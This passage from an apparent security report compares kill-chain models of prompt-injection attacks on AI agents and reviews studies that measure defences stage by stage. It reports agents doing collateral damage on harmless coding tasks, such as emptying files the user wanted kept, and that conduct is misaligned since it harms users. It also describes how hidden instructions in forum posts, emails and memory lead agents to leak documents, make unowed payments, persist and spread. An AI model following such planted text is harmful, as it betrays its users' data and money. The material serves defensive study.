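3. **Delivery.** The file reaches the target, most often by email, through a website or on a USB drive.
4. **Exploitation.** The code runs, usually because of a software flaw and sometimes because a user falls for a trick.
5. **Installation.** The code installs a hidden program that preserves the attacker's access.
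6. **Command and control.** The program contacts a server on the internet, through which the attacker operates the machine.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The attacker steals data, damages it, or uses the machine to reach others.

Hutchins and colleagues meant the model for planning defences. They drew a grid with the seven stages as rows and six responses as columns: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software on the machine can detect an attack, and a patch for the flaw denies it. An empty cell means the organisation has no way to make that response at that stage.

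Analysts also used the stages to learn from failed attacks. In the paper's example, one group makes three attempts in seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery, examine the file and find an exploit for a flaw they had no protection against. In March the group sends the same exploit in new packaging and by a new route, which gets past the defences at those two stages, but another mitigation stops the attack. By June the defenders have protections at every stage from weaponisation to command and control.

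This kind of learning requires analysts to work backwards. If they catch an intruder at the command-and-control stage, the five earlier stages must already have succeeded. They can't block the next delivery unless they find out how the malicious file arrived.

### The argument that one broken link is enough

Hutchins and colleagues write that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". They conclude, against the usual view, that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

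1. An attacker reaches the objective only by completing every stage.
2. The stages come in a fixed order, so blocking one prevents all the later ones.
3. Defenders can observe at least some of the stages in time to act.
4. Attackers reuse tools and servers to keep their costs down, so what defenders learn from one attempt helps them block the next.
5. One working mitigation therefore stops an attempt, and defenders who adapt faster than the attackers can go on stopping them.

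The claim that every stage is necessary fits the attacks Lockheed Martin was tracking, in which malware arrived from outside. It fits less well when the attacker already has access, since an employee stealing files or an outsider with a working password does not need to deliver or install anything. In 2011, Lockheed Martin found an intruder using legitimate credentials on its network.

A fixed order is also too simple. Hutchins and colleagues mention intruders who want a machine only as a stepping stone to others, and who then repeat parts of the sequence. The larger problem is that a chain describes one route, while a network usually has several, as in Singhal and Ou's example. Breaking a link stops that attempt, but the attacker may have another way in.

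Defenders can't observe every stage either. Weaponisation happens on the attacker's own computers, so analysts have to infer it from the file that arrives. An intruder with a valid password looks like an employee. Lockheed Martin stopped the 2011 intruder, and Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) presents the case as a success for the kill chain. But Steve Adegbite, then the company's director of cybersecurity, said "we almost missed it", because staff at first took the activity for that of a new colleague.

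The assumption that attackers reuse their tools was reasonable for groups whose malware took skilled people months to build, but it is less reasonable as tools take less time and money to change.

Hutchins and colleagues argue that an attacker has to get through every stage of an attack, so a defender can stop it at any one of them. Security staff often say the opposite, that an attacker has to succeed only once while defenders have to succeed every time. These can both be true because the first describes a single attempt and the second describes repeated attempts. If an attacker tries a hundred times, the defender has to stop all hundred. The effort and money needed for another attempt therefore matter a great deal, and so does whether the mitigation is deterministic, like a patch, or probabilistic, like a refusal.

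### NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain

NVIDIA, which makes the chips that run most large models, published its AI Kill Chain in September 2025. It covers attacks on AI applications and leaves out attackers who use AI against others. There are five stages:

1. **Recon.** The attacker studies the application to learn how outside data reaches the model, which tools the model can call, where the filters are and what the application remembers. This often involves sending test inputs and watching the errors that come back.
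2. **Poison.** The attacker places hostile input where the model will process it. This includes direct and indirect prompt injection, and also tampering with training data.
3. **Hijack.** The model processes the input and produces output that serves the attacker, such as a tool call with the attacker's chosen values or an answer with private data hidden in it.
4. **Persist.** The hostile input stays in the conversation, the agent's memory, a shared database or the agent's plan, and can act again.
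5. **Impact.** The output reaches a tool or service that changes something, for example by approving a payment or sending a message.

For agents, NVIDIA adds a loop called iterate/pivot, which runs from persist back to poison in its diagram. An attacker who controls an agent can rewrite its goals, use it to plant hostile text in more places, or make it fetch new instructions each time it runs. Simple applications that follow a fixed procedure may never enter the loop.

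NVIDIA gives the example of an application that answers questions from a company's documents. The attacker learns from public documentation that the database holds valuable information behind access controls, and finds by testing that the application also collects comments from a developer forum. The attacker posts a comment with invisible instructions on the forum. When another user asks about the comment's topic, the application retrieves the comment along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and encodes the documents in its answer, and the user's browser sends them to the attacker's server when it displays the page.

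NVIDIA suggests ways to interrupt the attack at almost every point. The application could remove invisible characters from forum posts, process public and internal text in separate model calls, or strip web addresses from answers. Any one of these would have stopped the theft as described, which supports the argument that breaking one link is enough to stop an attack by this route.

The persist stage, by contrast, helped the attacker but was unnecessary for the theft under the counterfactual test, because the first theft did not depend on any later one. NVIDIA calls persistence "automatic" here because the comment can act again for as long as it remains in the database, and the attacker did nothing extra to achieve this. A defender who deleted the comment after its first use would have limited the damage but not prevented the first theft.

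### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues call their model the promptware kill chain. "Promptware" is their word for input, in any form, that someone gives a language-model application in order to misuse its permissions. An early version of the model had five stages, and the current one has seven. The first two are initial access, by which they mean getting hostile text into the model's context, and privilege escalation, by which they mean bypassing the model's refusals.

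The next stage is reconnaissance, in which the hostile text gets the model to reveal which services, data and abilities it has. The attack then uses this information without the attacker having to be present. Brodt and colleagues do not use the term for the attacker's own preparations.

Persistence, the fourth stage, takes two forms. In the weaker form, the hostile text sits in a store such as an email archive and affects the agent only when a search retrieves it. Its effect fades as newer messages displace it in the search results. In the stronger form, the text is in the agent's own memory, which the application loads into every conversation.

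In the fifth stage, command and control, the planted text tells the agent to check a page the attacker controls and follow whatever instructions are there. The attacker can then change the agent's instructions without another injection. Brodt and colleagues say an attack can proceed without this stage.

In lateral movement, the attack spreads beyond where it started. Brodt and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. A compromised email assistant may copy the hostile text into the messages it sends, spreading it to other people's assistants. An assistant with broad permissions may act on other apps or devices. Hostile text may also pass through an ordinary business process, such as one that automatically sends customers' support tickets to a system that programmers' agents read.

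The last stage, actions on objective, is the harm itself.

### Where the models differ

| | 2011 kill chain | NVIDIA, 2025 | Promptware, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Seven | Five and a loop | Seven |
| Reconnaissance | First, by the attacker | First, by the attacker | Third, by the compromised model |
| Hostile text reaches the model | Not covered | Second stage, "poison" | First stage, "initial access" |
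| Refusal bypass | Not covered | No separate stage; would fall under "hijack" | Second stage, under the name "privilege escalation" |
| Lasting foothold | Fifth | Fourth | Fourth |
| Remote control | Sixth | Part of the loop | Fifth, optional |
| Harm | Seventh | Fifth | Seventh |

The disagreement over reconnaissance is mostly about what the word means. An attacker may study an application before writing the hostile text, and that text may then cause the model to list its tools. An attack can include both activities, and they call for different defences. A company can watch for strangers probing its application and remove technical details from error messages. Those measures don't help once the hostile text has reached the agent and the agent is examining its own tools, which it may also do during normal work.

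A more serious difference between the models is how they treat refusals. In NVIDIA's kill chain, training a model to resist injection is one of several defences against hijacking, and an attack fits the chain equally well whether or not it meets a refusal. The promptware model makes bypassing refusals a separate stage. This draws attention to attacks where the bypass matters, but readers may conclude that it is a normal part of every attack.

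Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* divides the same events into only four steps. It has no separate stages for remote control and spreading, because Pillar, which tests AI systems for companies, treats them as things that happen when an agent makes one tool call after another. Specialists looking at similar attacks have arrived at four, five and seven stages, so the number probably depends more on what each author wants to emphasise than on the attacks.

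None of the three adaptations covers people who run agents against others, like the espionage group that used Claude Code. The 2011 model suits those attacks better because the victims are ordinary networks. The attackers bypassed Claude's refusals as part of their preparation, which the victims could not see.

### MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue without a fixed order

MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue that contains the *LLM Jailbreak* entry, uses a matrix instead. Each column is a tactic, meaning something an attacker wants to achieve, such as persistence or stealing credentials, and the entries in the column are techniques for achieving it. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. EC-Council, which trains security staff, reports 170 techniques, including narrower variants, and 35 countermeasures.

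Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The two new ones are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. Access can range from sending the model questions to holding a full copy. An attacker might prepare by building a substitute model to practise on.

The matrix's 16 columns run roughly from reconnaissance to impact, like the stages of a kill chain, but an attack need not use every column or go through them from left to right. An analyst identifies the techniques used in a particular case and then works out their order. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (MITRE CTID, 2026) did this for incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without constant supervision. The center matched the attackers' behaviour to techniques in the catalogue, diagrammed the sequence, and looked for chokepoints,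 the techniques that attackers rely on.

A chokepoint, such as the flaw shared by all three routes in Singhal and Ou's network, is a better place to intervene than an arbitrary link. A kill chain drawn for one route would have shown that flaw as one link among several, without indicating that it mattered more than the others.

A catalogue can also grow without a redesign. In September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), far fewer than it had eight months later. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now publishes a release every month and has expanded its coverage of agents. Each technique also has a grade for the evidence behind it. The lowest grade, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research setting, so a company can tell such entries apart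 from better-established threats.

This flexibility means ATLAS gives developers less guidance on what an attacker might do next. It lists possibilities, whereas a kill chain specifies the next step, though that step may be wrong.

ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, while attacks that use AI against ordinary networks belong in ATT&CK. ATT&CK version 20, from October 2026, added techniques that involve AI. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) also list a new entry for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

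### The survey of 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues tested their model on 36 incidents and studies published between February 2023 and January 2026. For each case, they recorded how the hostile text got in and which technique, if any, belonged to each later stage, then counted the stages.

In one kill-chain model, the calendar attack on Google's assistant has five stages. The invitation gave the attacker initial access, and its text gave the assistant a new role, which counts as privilege escalation. The invitation stayed in the calendar, which counts as persistence. The assistant moved from the calendar to a video-calling app, which counts as lateral movement, and streaming the victim's video was the objective. The attack had no reconnaissance or command-and-control stage.

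| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Five stages | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2025 and January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 9 | 11 |

No case had more than five stages. The paper gives inconsistent counts of the cases that reached four, with at least 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction and a total of 22 in the table of results. The 15 is correct for the last period alone. The 21 may be a slip, since it is also the number of cases in that period. The differences don't affect the argument, but 22 is the figure to quote.

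Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown from two or three stages to four or more. Most of that growth happened between 2023 and 2024, when the average rose from 2.7 stages to 3.8, but the 2023 average is based on only three cases. The average then rose to 4.0 in the last period. The share of cases with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% afterwards, but coding three of the later cases differently would erase that increase. Lateral movement appears in only eight of the 21 most recent cases, although Brodt and colleagues describe it as a standard component of these attacks.

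Only two cases had command and control as the kill-chain model defines it. One was a demonstration against ChatGPT in October 2024, which planted instructions in the assistant's memory to keep fetching new commands from a web page. The other was Reprompt. Attackers also gained remote control of the computer in several other cases, where the injection got an agent to run code that installed ordinary malware. Brodt and colleagues leave these out of the count because the control ran through the malware, not the language model. An attacker who can already run code on a machine has little reason to keep sending the agent instructions in English.

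### How well the stages fit the cases

The privilege escalation column is the hardest to interpret. Besides the twelve control bypasses and three blank entries, it has ten instruction overrides, in which the hostile text contains instructions to disregard earlier ones. Only three other entries are clearly attempts to overcome a model's refusal, by role-play or by disguising the meaning of a request. The remaining eight are of other kinds.

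An instruction override does not necessarily defeat a refusal. In the October 2024 attack on ChatGPT, the override led the assistant to save a note in its memory, which is an ordinary function, and the survey does not describe ChatGPT declining to do it. The override changed whose instructions the model followed, as any successful injection does, so the survey may be counting one event as two stages.

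The calendar attack has a similar problem. In the five-stage version of the paper, Brodt and colleagues list its privilege escalation as a delayed tool call, which got around Google's limit on acting just after reading outside content. In the current version, they attribute it to persuading the assistant that it had a new role. Both happened, but the delayed call bypasses a control while the persuasion resembles a jailbreak, and they need different fixes. Since the same researchers described this stage in two ways, other analysts would probably disagree more.

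The rule for persistence also raises the totals. Nine of the persistence entries are of the weaker form, in which the hostile text stays in a data store until a search retrieves it. Any attack that arrives by email or calendar invitation can count as persistent, because those messages stay where they were delivered. This adds a stage to the count even though the attacker did nothing more, as in NVIDIA's forum example. If more researchers now test assistants that read email, the average number of stages will rise even if the attacks are no more elaborate.

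The number of stages also does not reliably indicate harm. By the model's definitions, the Freysa contest had three stages (a message, a refusal bypass and a payment), and the winner emptied the fund. Many five-stage demonstrations caused no losses.

Most of the cases are demonstrations by security researchers, who have good reasons to publish attacks that are new or elaborate. A simple injection that got an assistant to forward one document would have been news in 2023 but would hardly be worth a report in 2026. Published attacks could therefore grow longer even if attacks by criminals stayed the same. The cases are also not independent. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, wrote more than ten of the works the survey cites. Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the survey, also took part in the two studies that it uses as its main examples of a long chain. One of those studies involved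 building a worm, which by definition has to persist and spread.

Davison (2026), in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*, reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were real attackers, though only the ones Anthropic caught, and they used a model for their own purposes, whereas the promptware survey covers attackers who turn someone else's agent against its owner. No comparable collection of real attacks on other people's agents seems to exist, which is partly why the survey relies on demonstrations.

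Brodt and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They write that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and that the model is "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". This is a fair answer to the complaint that many attacks lack a refusal bypass or a foothold. A developer can ask what an attacker could do at each of the seven stages and find weaknesses they would have missed by thinking only of "prompt injection". The answer works less well for the statistics, because if the boundaries between stages are loose, so are the counts. A rise from 3.8 stages to 4.0 may reflect only how Brodt and colleagues separated the stages.

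### Breaking a link in an attack on an agent

The argument that breaking one link stops an attack applies only to stages that every attack must pass through, and attacks on agents have few such stages. For example, a hidden instruction can make an agent forward a timetable without any refusal bypass, reconnaissance, lasting foothold or remote control, so perfect protection at all four of those stages would not prevent the leak.

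Shorter chains also give defenders fewer chances to stop an attack. Suppose the defences at each stage independently stop 30% of the attacks that reach them. Seven stages would stop 92% of attacks (1 − 0.7⁷), but three would stop only 66% (1 − 0.7³). A security team that plans for seven stages will therefore overestimate its protection against a three-stage attack, even if every defence works as expected.

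Several stages may also happen in a single run of the model. One email can enter the context, get past a refusal and make the model look through its tools. The 2011 defenders could place separate equipment at the mail server, on the employee's computer and at the edge of the network. An agent's operator usually sees only the text that goes in and the tool calls that come out, and has to interrupt the attack at one of those two points.

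Hutchins and colleagues could also count on attackers to reuse their tools, because rewriting malware took work. Rewording an email takes seconds, and a language model can do it thousands of times. The Nx attacker reworded the malware's request during the attack. Defenders can still learn to recognise things that are harder to replace, such as the server that receives stolen data.

Brodt and colleagues and NVIDIA both advise defenders to assume that hostile text will reach the model, and to concentrate on breaking later links in the chain. The harmful action is the only later link that every successful attack must include. NVIDIA therefore recommends narrow tools and approval for sensitive actions, regardless of what happened earlier in the chain.

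Even this link is hard to break when the harmful action is also part of the agent's normal work. For example, the office assistant's job includes forwarding timetables.

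## Measuring defences stage by stage

To find out where a system stops attacks, testers have to count how many get past each stage. Most tests of agents report only a final success rate, the share of all attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. A stage-level rate is the share of attacks reaching a stage that get past it.

Suppose the office assistant works from a research agent's notes on web pages. Testers plant a hostile instruction on 100 web pages, and no salary letter leaves the company, so the final success rate is 0%. The research agent may have left the instruction out of its notes every time, or it may have copied the instruction every time and the office assistant refused to follow it. In the first case, the company can move the office assistant to a cheaper model without losing the research agent's protection, but in the second, the same change could let every attack through.

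Stage-level rates are mainly useful because they show where attacks stopped, and therefore which part of a system to keep and which to repair. They also help to distinguish attacks that a defence stopped from those that failed for other reasons. *Prismata* (2026) reports that its defence for web agents cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, but the defence itself neutralised only 93.1% of attacks. About 6% failed for other reasons, such as the agent ignoring the hostile text unaided. An engineer who saw only the final rate would credit the defence with those failures too.

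### Wang's marker study

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, followed injected instructions through small agent systems in March and April 2026. The study has 950 runs on five models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek Chat v3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents' task was always to summarise some material and email the summary. In the attacked runs, injected text told them to send a report to an outside address as well. Each injection contained a harmless marker, a random string that a program could search for in every tool call and result. Wang recorded how far the marker got:

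- exposed: a tool returned text containing the marker to an agent
- persisted: an agent wrote the marker into shared memory
- relayed: another agent read the marker from that memory
- executed: an agent put the marker in an outgoing message

Of the 950 runs, 764 used text, and the rest used other formats, mainly PDF files. The text runs included 428 attacks without any added defence. In all 428, the marker reached an agent, and the results differed only after that. GPT-4o-mini sent the marker out in 53% of its runs, DeepSeek in 25%, GPT-5-mini in 3%, and the two Claude models in none.

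The clearest evidence of where attacks stop comes from a setup with two agents running the same model. The first agent reads a hostile web page and writes a summary to shared memory, and the second reads the summary and sends a report.

| Model | Runs | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
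| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

17 attacks failed because GPT-5-mini left the marker out when it wrote the first agent's summary. The other three succeeded at every stage. A developer using GPT-5-mini would learn from this that the summary is the only step providing any protection.

Wang does not know why Claude's summaries omitted the marker. Safety training may be the reason, or Claude may have left out an instruction to email a stranger because it didn't belong in a good summary. The marker is a random string, so a summary could drop it but keep the instruction, and the log would then show the attack as stopped when it wasn't. A model that quoted the marker while refusing would be wrongly counted as having carried out the attack. Wang checked 22 successful text attacks by hand and found no such error, although the results by channel list 49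 successes.

### One model with rates of 0% and 100%

DeepSeek followed none of the 24 injections that were already in its memory when the session began, but all eight that arrived in a tool result. Testing only one of these channels would have made it look either safe or defenceless. Its overall rate of 25% describes neither channel and depends on how many runs of each kind Wang did.

These samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for no successes in 24 runs extends up to 14%, and the interval for eight in eight extends down to 68%. The gap is still too large to attribute to chance. But all the runs used one type of task, at a setting that removes most of a model's randomness, so 24 runs are weaker evidence than 24 different attacks would be. Wang suggests that DeepSeek gives less weight to stored records than to live tool results, but its outputs alone can't confirm this.

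Wang also tried four defences: a keyword filter on what agents write to memory, a classifier that inspects their outgoing queries, tags that mark tool results as documents, and all three together. None stopped any attack on GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek, either in the relay or when a tool returned the injection. Wang explains that the defences did not cover the channels the attacks used. The classifier inspected what agents sent, so it missed the hostile text in what they received. The keyword filter checked only what agents wrote to memory, so it could not catch text that someone had planted there before the session.

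That explanation fits those two gaps well. It doesn't explain why the filter failed in the relay, where an agent did write the hostile text to memory, or why the tags failed, since Wang describes them as enclosing tool results. In the later PDF tests, the same filter stopped every attack, in groups of three to six runs. Still, a defence that works on one channel may fail on another, so a company needs a separate rate for each channel through which outsiders' text can reach its agents.

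The PDF tests also show that a final attack success rate can make a broken agent look safe. Claude and GPT-5-mini both had a rate of 0%, but Claude read the hostile text and left it out of the summary, while GPT-5-mini did not open the PDF in any of its 18 runs.

Wang then paired different models and ran each pair three times. When Claude Haiku wrote the notes, no marker reached the shared memory. When Claude Haiku read notes written by GPT-4o-mini, it sent the marker out in two of the three runs. Wang recommends putting a model that filters well wherever agents write to shared memory. The recommendation is worth testing further, but the confidence interval for the two-in-three result extends from 21% to 94%.

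Wang concludes that prompt injection is a problem of the pipeline and not of the model's capability. The relay results don't really support that contrast, because success ranged from 0% to 100% across models in the same pipeline. The five models are also no longer the newest, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

### Engagement and completion

In Wang's relay, an attack that got into the shared memory always succeeded. Web agents, by contrast, often start on the attacker's task but don't complete it. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) planted instructions in posts and comments on copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for software projects. The user's task was simple, such as upvoting a post, while the planted task was harmful, such as deleting a project. A language model judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task, and a program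 checked whether the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

Attacks diverted the agents in 17–86% of cases, depending on the model and the software around it, but no agent completed more than 17% of the attacks. OpenAI's o1 had the highest figures on both measures. Of 84 attacks, 72 diverted it and it completed 14. Evtimov and colleagues call this gap "security by incompetence". They reviewed a set of GPT-4o's runs by hand and found that the agent began to follow the attacker in nearly half. It sometimes returned to the user's task, but often it got confused and clicked on things that helped neither the user nor the attacker. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a test of agents that operate a whole computer, also reports attempts and successes separately.

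Counting diversions, the earlier stage, is useful when completed attacks are too rare to compare. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B to ignore injected instructions and tested it on the same 84 attacks. Completed attacks fell from two to none, which could easily be chance, but diversions fell from 17 to one, which is strong evidence that the training worked.

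*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) measured the same gap with REEF, a benchmark of nine simulated websites modelled on services such as Slack and Walmart. Most of its attacks show the agent a button or link. The agent counts as engaging if it clicks, and the attack counts as reaching its goal if the unauthorised change is in place when the run ends. The table gives both rates for an adaptive attacker, first averaged over eight models and then for two recent ones.

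| Where the hostile text appears | All eight models: engaged / reached goal | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 52.4% / 17.1% | 5.4% / 0.5% | 2.3% / 2.3% |
| Notice or banner | 47.0% / 17.8% | 2.5% / 0% | 1.9% / 0% |
| Advertisement | 34.6% / 13.9% | 3.9% / 0% | 1.8% / 0% |
| Ordinary page content | 25.8% / 15.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2.2% |
| The user's own instruction | – / 31.5% | – / 32.5% | – / 39.8% |

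Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the attacker's goal in 2.2% of the attacks through ordinary page content without clicking the planted link. Because agents can reach the goal without clicking, dividing the rate of reaching the goal by the rate of clicking doesn't give a true stage-level rate. REEF also counts an attack as a failure if the agent undoes the change before the run ends. That is reasonable for a changed setting, but less so if the change exposed private data in the meantime.

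In the last row, the attacker's text is attached to the user's request, and both recent models did badly. The paper gives Claude Sonnet 5.5's figure as 32.9% in its discussion but 39.8% in its detailed results. A model has little basis for treating text as hostile when it arrives as its user's instruction, as Anthropic found when an employee pasted a harmful prompt into Claude Code. A model that resists hostile web pages may therefore do little to protect a user who pastes in a stranger's text.

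### Safety or lack of skill

An agent that clicks on a hostile pop-up may still fail to do what the attacker wants, for example because it notices the deception and goes back to work, or because it gets lost in a menu. The first kind of failure will probably continue to protect the agent's owner, but the second will disappear as agents improve. If agents finished everything they started, the success rate of pop-ups across REEF's eight models would rise from 17.1% to about 52%.

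The older agents in WASP seem to have failed at the attacker's tasks mostly because they lacked skill, since GPT-4o often made mistakes after it began following the attacker's instructions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely engaged with hostile pages, but the last row of the table shows that they could carry out the attacker's tasks when they took the instruction to be the user's. Their low rates on hostile pages are therefore much better evidence of safety than the older agents' failures.

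On WASP, newer models seem harder to divert, but more likely to complete the attacker's task once diverted. The *Meta-SecAlign* paper reports that attacks diverted Gemini 2.5 Flash 37 times and that the model completed the attacker's task in 12 of those cases, or about a third, compared with a fifth for o1. Only one attack diverted Gemini 3 Pro, and it succeeded. None diverted GPT-5.

These figures may overstate how well the newer models resist attacks, because WASP's attacks are fixed and well known. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that the original attacks no longer work on recent models. When the researchers strengthened the attacks, 17% succeeded against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.

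Greater skill can also make an agent more vulnerable. The *Meta-SecAlign* paper found that, among three Llama models without special training against injection, the most capable had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison. *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) similarly reports that attacks to make an agent post something online succeeded mostly on the newest and strongest models, although GPT-5.1 was highly capable and nearly immune. The danger therefore grows with skill unless developers also make agents less willing to engage.

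Testers have found several ways to stop an agent's incompetence from affecting its security score. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion on WASP as a successful attack, even if the agent doesn't finish the attacker's task. This overstates the current danger, but the score won't become misleading just because agents get better at finishing tasks. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also calculates the attack success rate for only the runs in which the agent completed its original task, and finds that it remains substantial. This excludes runs that failed through incompetence, but it also excludes any run in which the attack itself ruined the user's task.

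*ceLLMate* (2025), which describes a sandbox for browser agents, tests the sandbox without a model. A script carried out WASP's 12 GitLab attacks directly, as a perfectly obedient and skilful agent would, and the sandbox blocked all 12. This is the most demanding of the three tests for a control outside the model, but it doesn't measure refusals.

### Refusal and competence when the user is the attacker

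The same question arises when the agent's own user is the attacker. A jailbreak may stop a model from refusing but leave it too incoherent to complete the task. AgentHarm, a benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to measure refusal and task completion separately. It gives agents simulated tools and asks them to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud. The public test set has 176 versions of 44 tasks, according to *When Refusals Fail* (2025). A harm score from 0 to 1 measures how much of the task the agent completed, and a language model separately judges whether the agent refused.

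Researchers can also calculate the harm score for only the tasks the agent did not refuse, and can give it harmless tasks to measure its ability. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) used these scores to compare several defences. All of them made agents refuse more of the harmless tasks, and those refusals, rather than failed attempts, caused much of the fall in performance.

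AgentHarm's two main scores can overlap. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that one refusal at any point marks the whole run as refused, because agents sometimes decline only after several tool calls. An agent that carries out half a fraud and then stops therefore counts as refusing, even though half the harm may be done.

No single benchmark has clearly replaced AgentHarm. *When Refusals Fail* extends it to very long prompts and still tracks refusal and completion separately. *The Agent in the Middle* (Yang and Hu, 2026) tests more directly what stops a malicious user, using reproductions of 44 known flaws in web applications. For each flaw, a script first attacked the site through the functions it offers to agents. A commercial agent then received the attacker's instructions and used the same functions. If the script succeeded and the agent did not,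 something in the agent had stopped the attack, such as a refusal or a mistake.

In the main setup, the agent carried out every attack that the script could, in at least one attempt, so 40 of the 44 flaws remained exploitable. In one case it supplied steps that the attacker had left out. Across the setups tested, changing the functions that the site offered moved the share of exploitable flaws between 39% and 95%, while changing the agent moved it by at most 4.5 percentage points. Neither refusals nor incompetence gave the site much protection against these attacks, though some of them consist of ordinary business operations, which a model has little reason to refuse.

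Skilled agents can also do damage when nobody is attacking. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless tasks and tested separately for success and for a particular kind of damage, such as emptying a file the user wanted to keep. Recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the damage. The benchmark kept only tasks on which earlier models did damage, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They do show that an agent's success at its task is no evidence that it worked safely.

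### Which action to block

Stage-level rates help developers choose what to repair, but a defence on a running system has to decide whether to allow the next action. Wang tried to detect attacks by measuring how far each tool call strayed from the task description, but for GPT-4o-mini the signal appeared only with the harmful call. The delay between reading the injection and acting on it is no better a guide, because GPT-4o-mini typically acted one step later, while DeepSeek sometimes took as many as 12.

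Liu, Han and colleagues studied this decision in *Blocking at the Boundary* (October 2026). They collected 479 successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex and paired each with a normal run of the same task. All the attacks took at least two steps and left the user's work largely intact. In one, an agent was processing refunds when a tool result falsely stated that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order and the amount against genuine records, and they matched. Three steps later, it paid $3,612.59 that nobody was owed. The rest of its report was correct.

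Detecting the attack on this run is not enough to decide which action to block, because the agent also issued two proper refunds, and blocking those would have harmed the business. Liu and colleagues therefore labelled each of 3,112 pending actions, meaning messages or tool calls that were ready but had not yet taken effect. An action should be blocked only if it results from the injection and advances the attacker's goal. Even in the attacked runs, 29% of the pending actions were legitimate.

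Exposure to text an attacker could have written is no basis for blocking an action either. Agents need such text for their normal work, so a rule that stopped every action drawing on it would have blocked 84–100% of the legitimate actions. Wang's finding that every text attack reached an agent therefore doesn't help a defender decide which actions to block.

Liu and colleagues built an auditor, a language model with some fixed checks, that traces each part of a pending action to its source. Using Claude Sonnet 5, it caught 86% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked 6–8% of the others. ARGUS, an earlier auditor using the same model, caught 44–47% and wrongly blocked 16–33%.

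ARGUS's results on Codex show the difference between judging runs and judging actions most clearly. The first action ARGUS blocked was a harmful one in 64% of the attacked runs and a legitimate one in another 19%. Counting every attacked run in which the auditor intervened would give ARGUS a score of 83%. The first action the new auditor blocked was harmful in 89% of the attacked runs and legitimate in 5%.

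These results come from recordings, so they do not show what the agents would have done after a block. All the attacks had already succeeded, so they can't show how common such attacks are, and none tried to deceive the auditor. The auditor's performance also depended on the model behind it, and with GPT-5.5 it caught only 68% of the harmful actions on Codex. It did worst on code review, where it caught 33–78% depending on the setup. Many of the misses there were final messages based on a report that the attack had already corrupted, or changes that the auditor judged too small to matter.

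## Measuring the whole stack of defences

Liu and colleagues built an auditor that caught 86% of harmful actions, so a company using it might want a second safeguard to catch some of the other 14%. How much the second safeguard helps depends on how often it misses the same actions as the auditor.

### The multiplication argument

The usual case for stacking safeguards, known as defence in depth, runs like this:

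1. Each layer misses only a small share of attacks.
2. An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it.
3. The layers miss attacks independently, so an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next.
4. The stack's miss rate is therefore the product of the layers' miss rates, which is tiny.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if they always failed in the same cases, the risk would stay at 10%, and nine of the techniques would add nothing. The paper is about making AI systems safe in general, but the same arithmetic applies to the filters around an agent.

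Developers can check the first premise by testing each layer. The second is false if an attack can bypass a layer, as text already stored in an agent's memory did in Wang's study.

Developers most often take the third premise for granted. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* recommends "multiple independent controls", but developers can't choose whether the controls they pick will fail independently. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots with seven layers of defence, multiplies the layers' estimated bypass rates and then adds a correction for shared weaknesses. It treats the correction as small for layers borrowed from different fields, such as aviation safety and cryptography. That is a reasonable guess given how the layers work, but it isn't based on measurements of what they miss.

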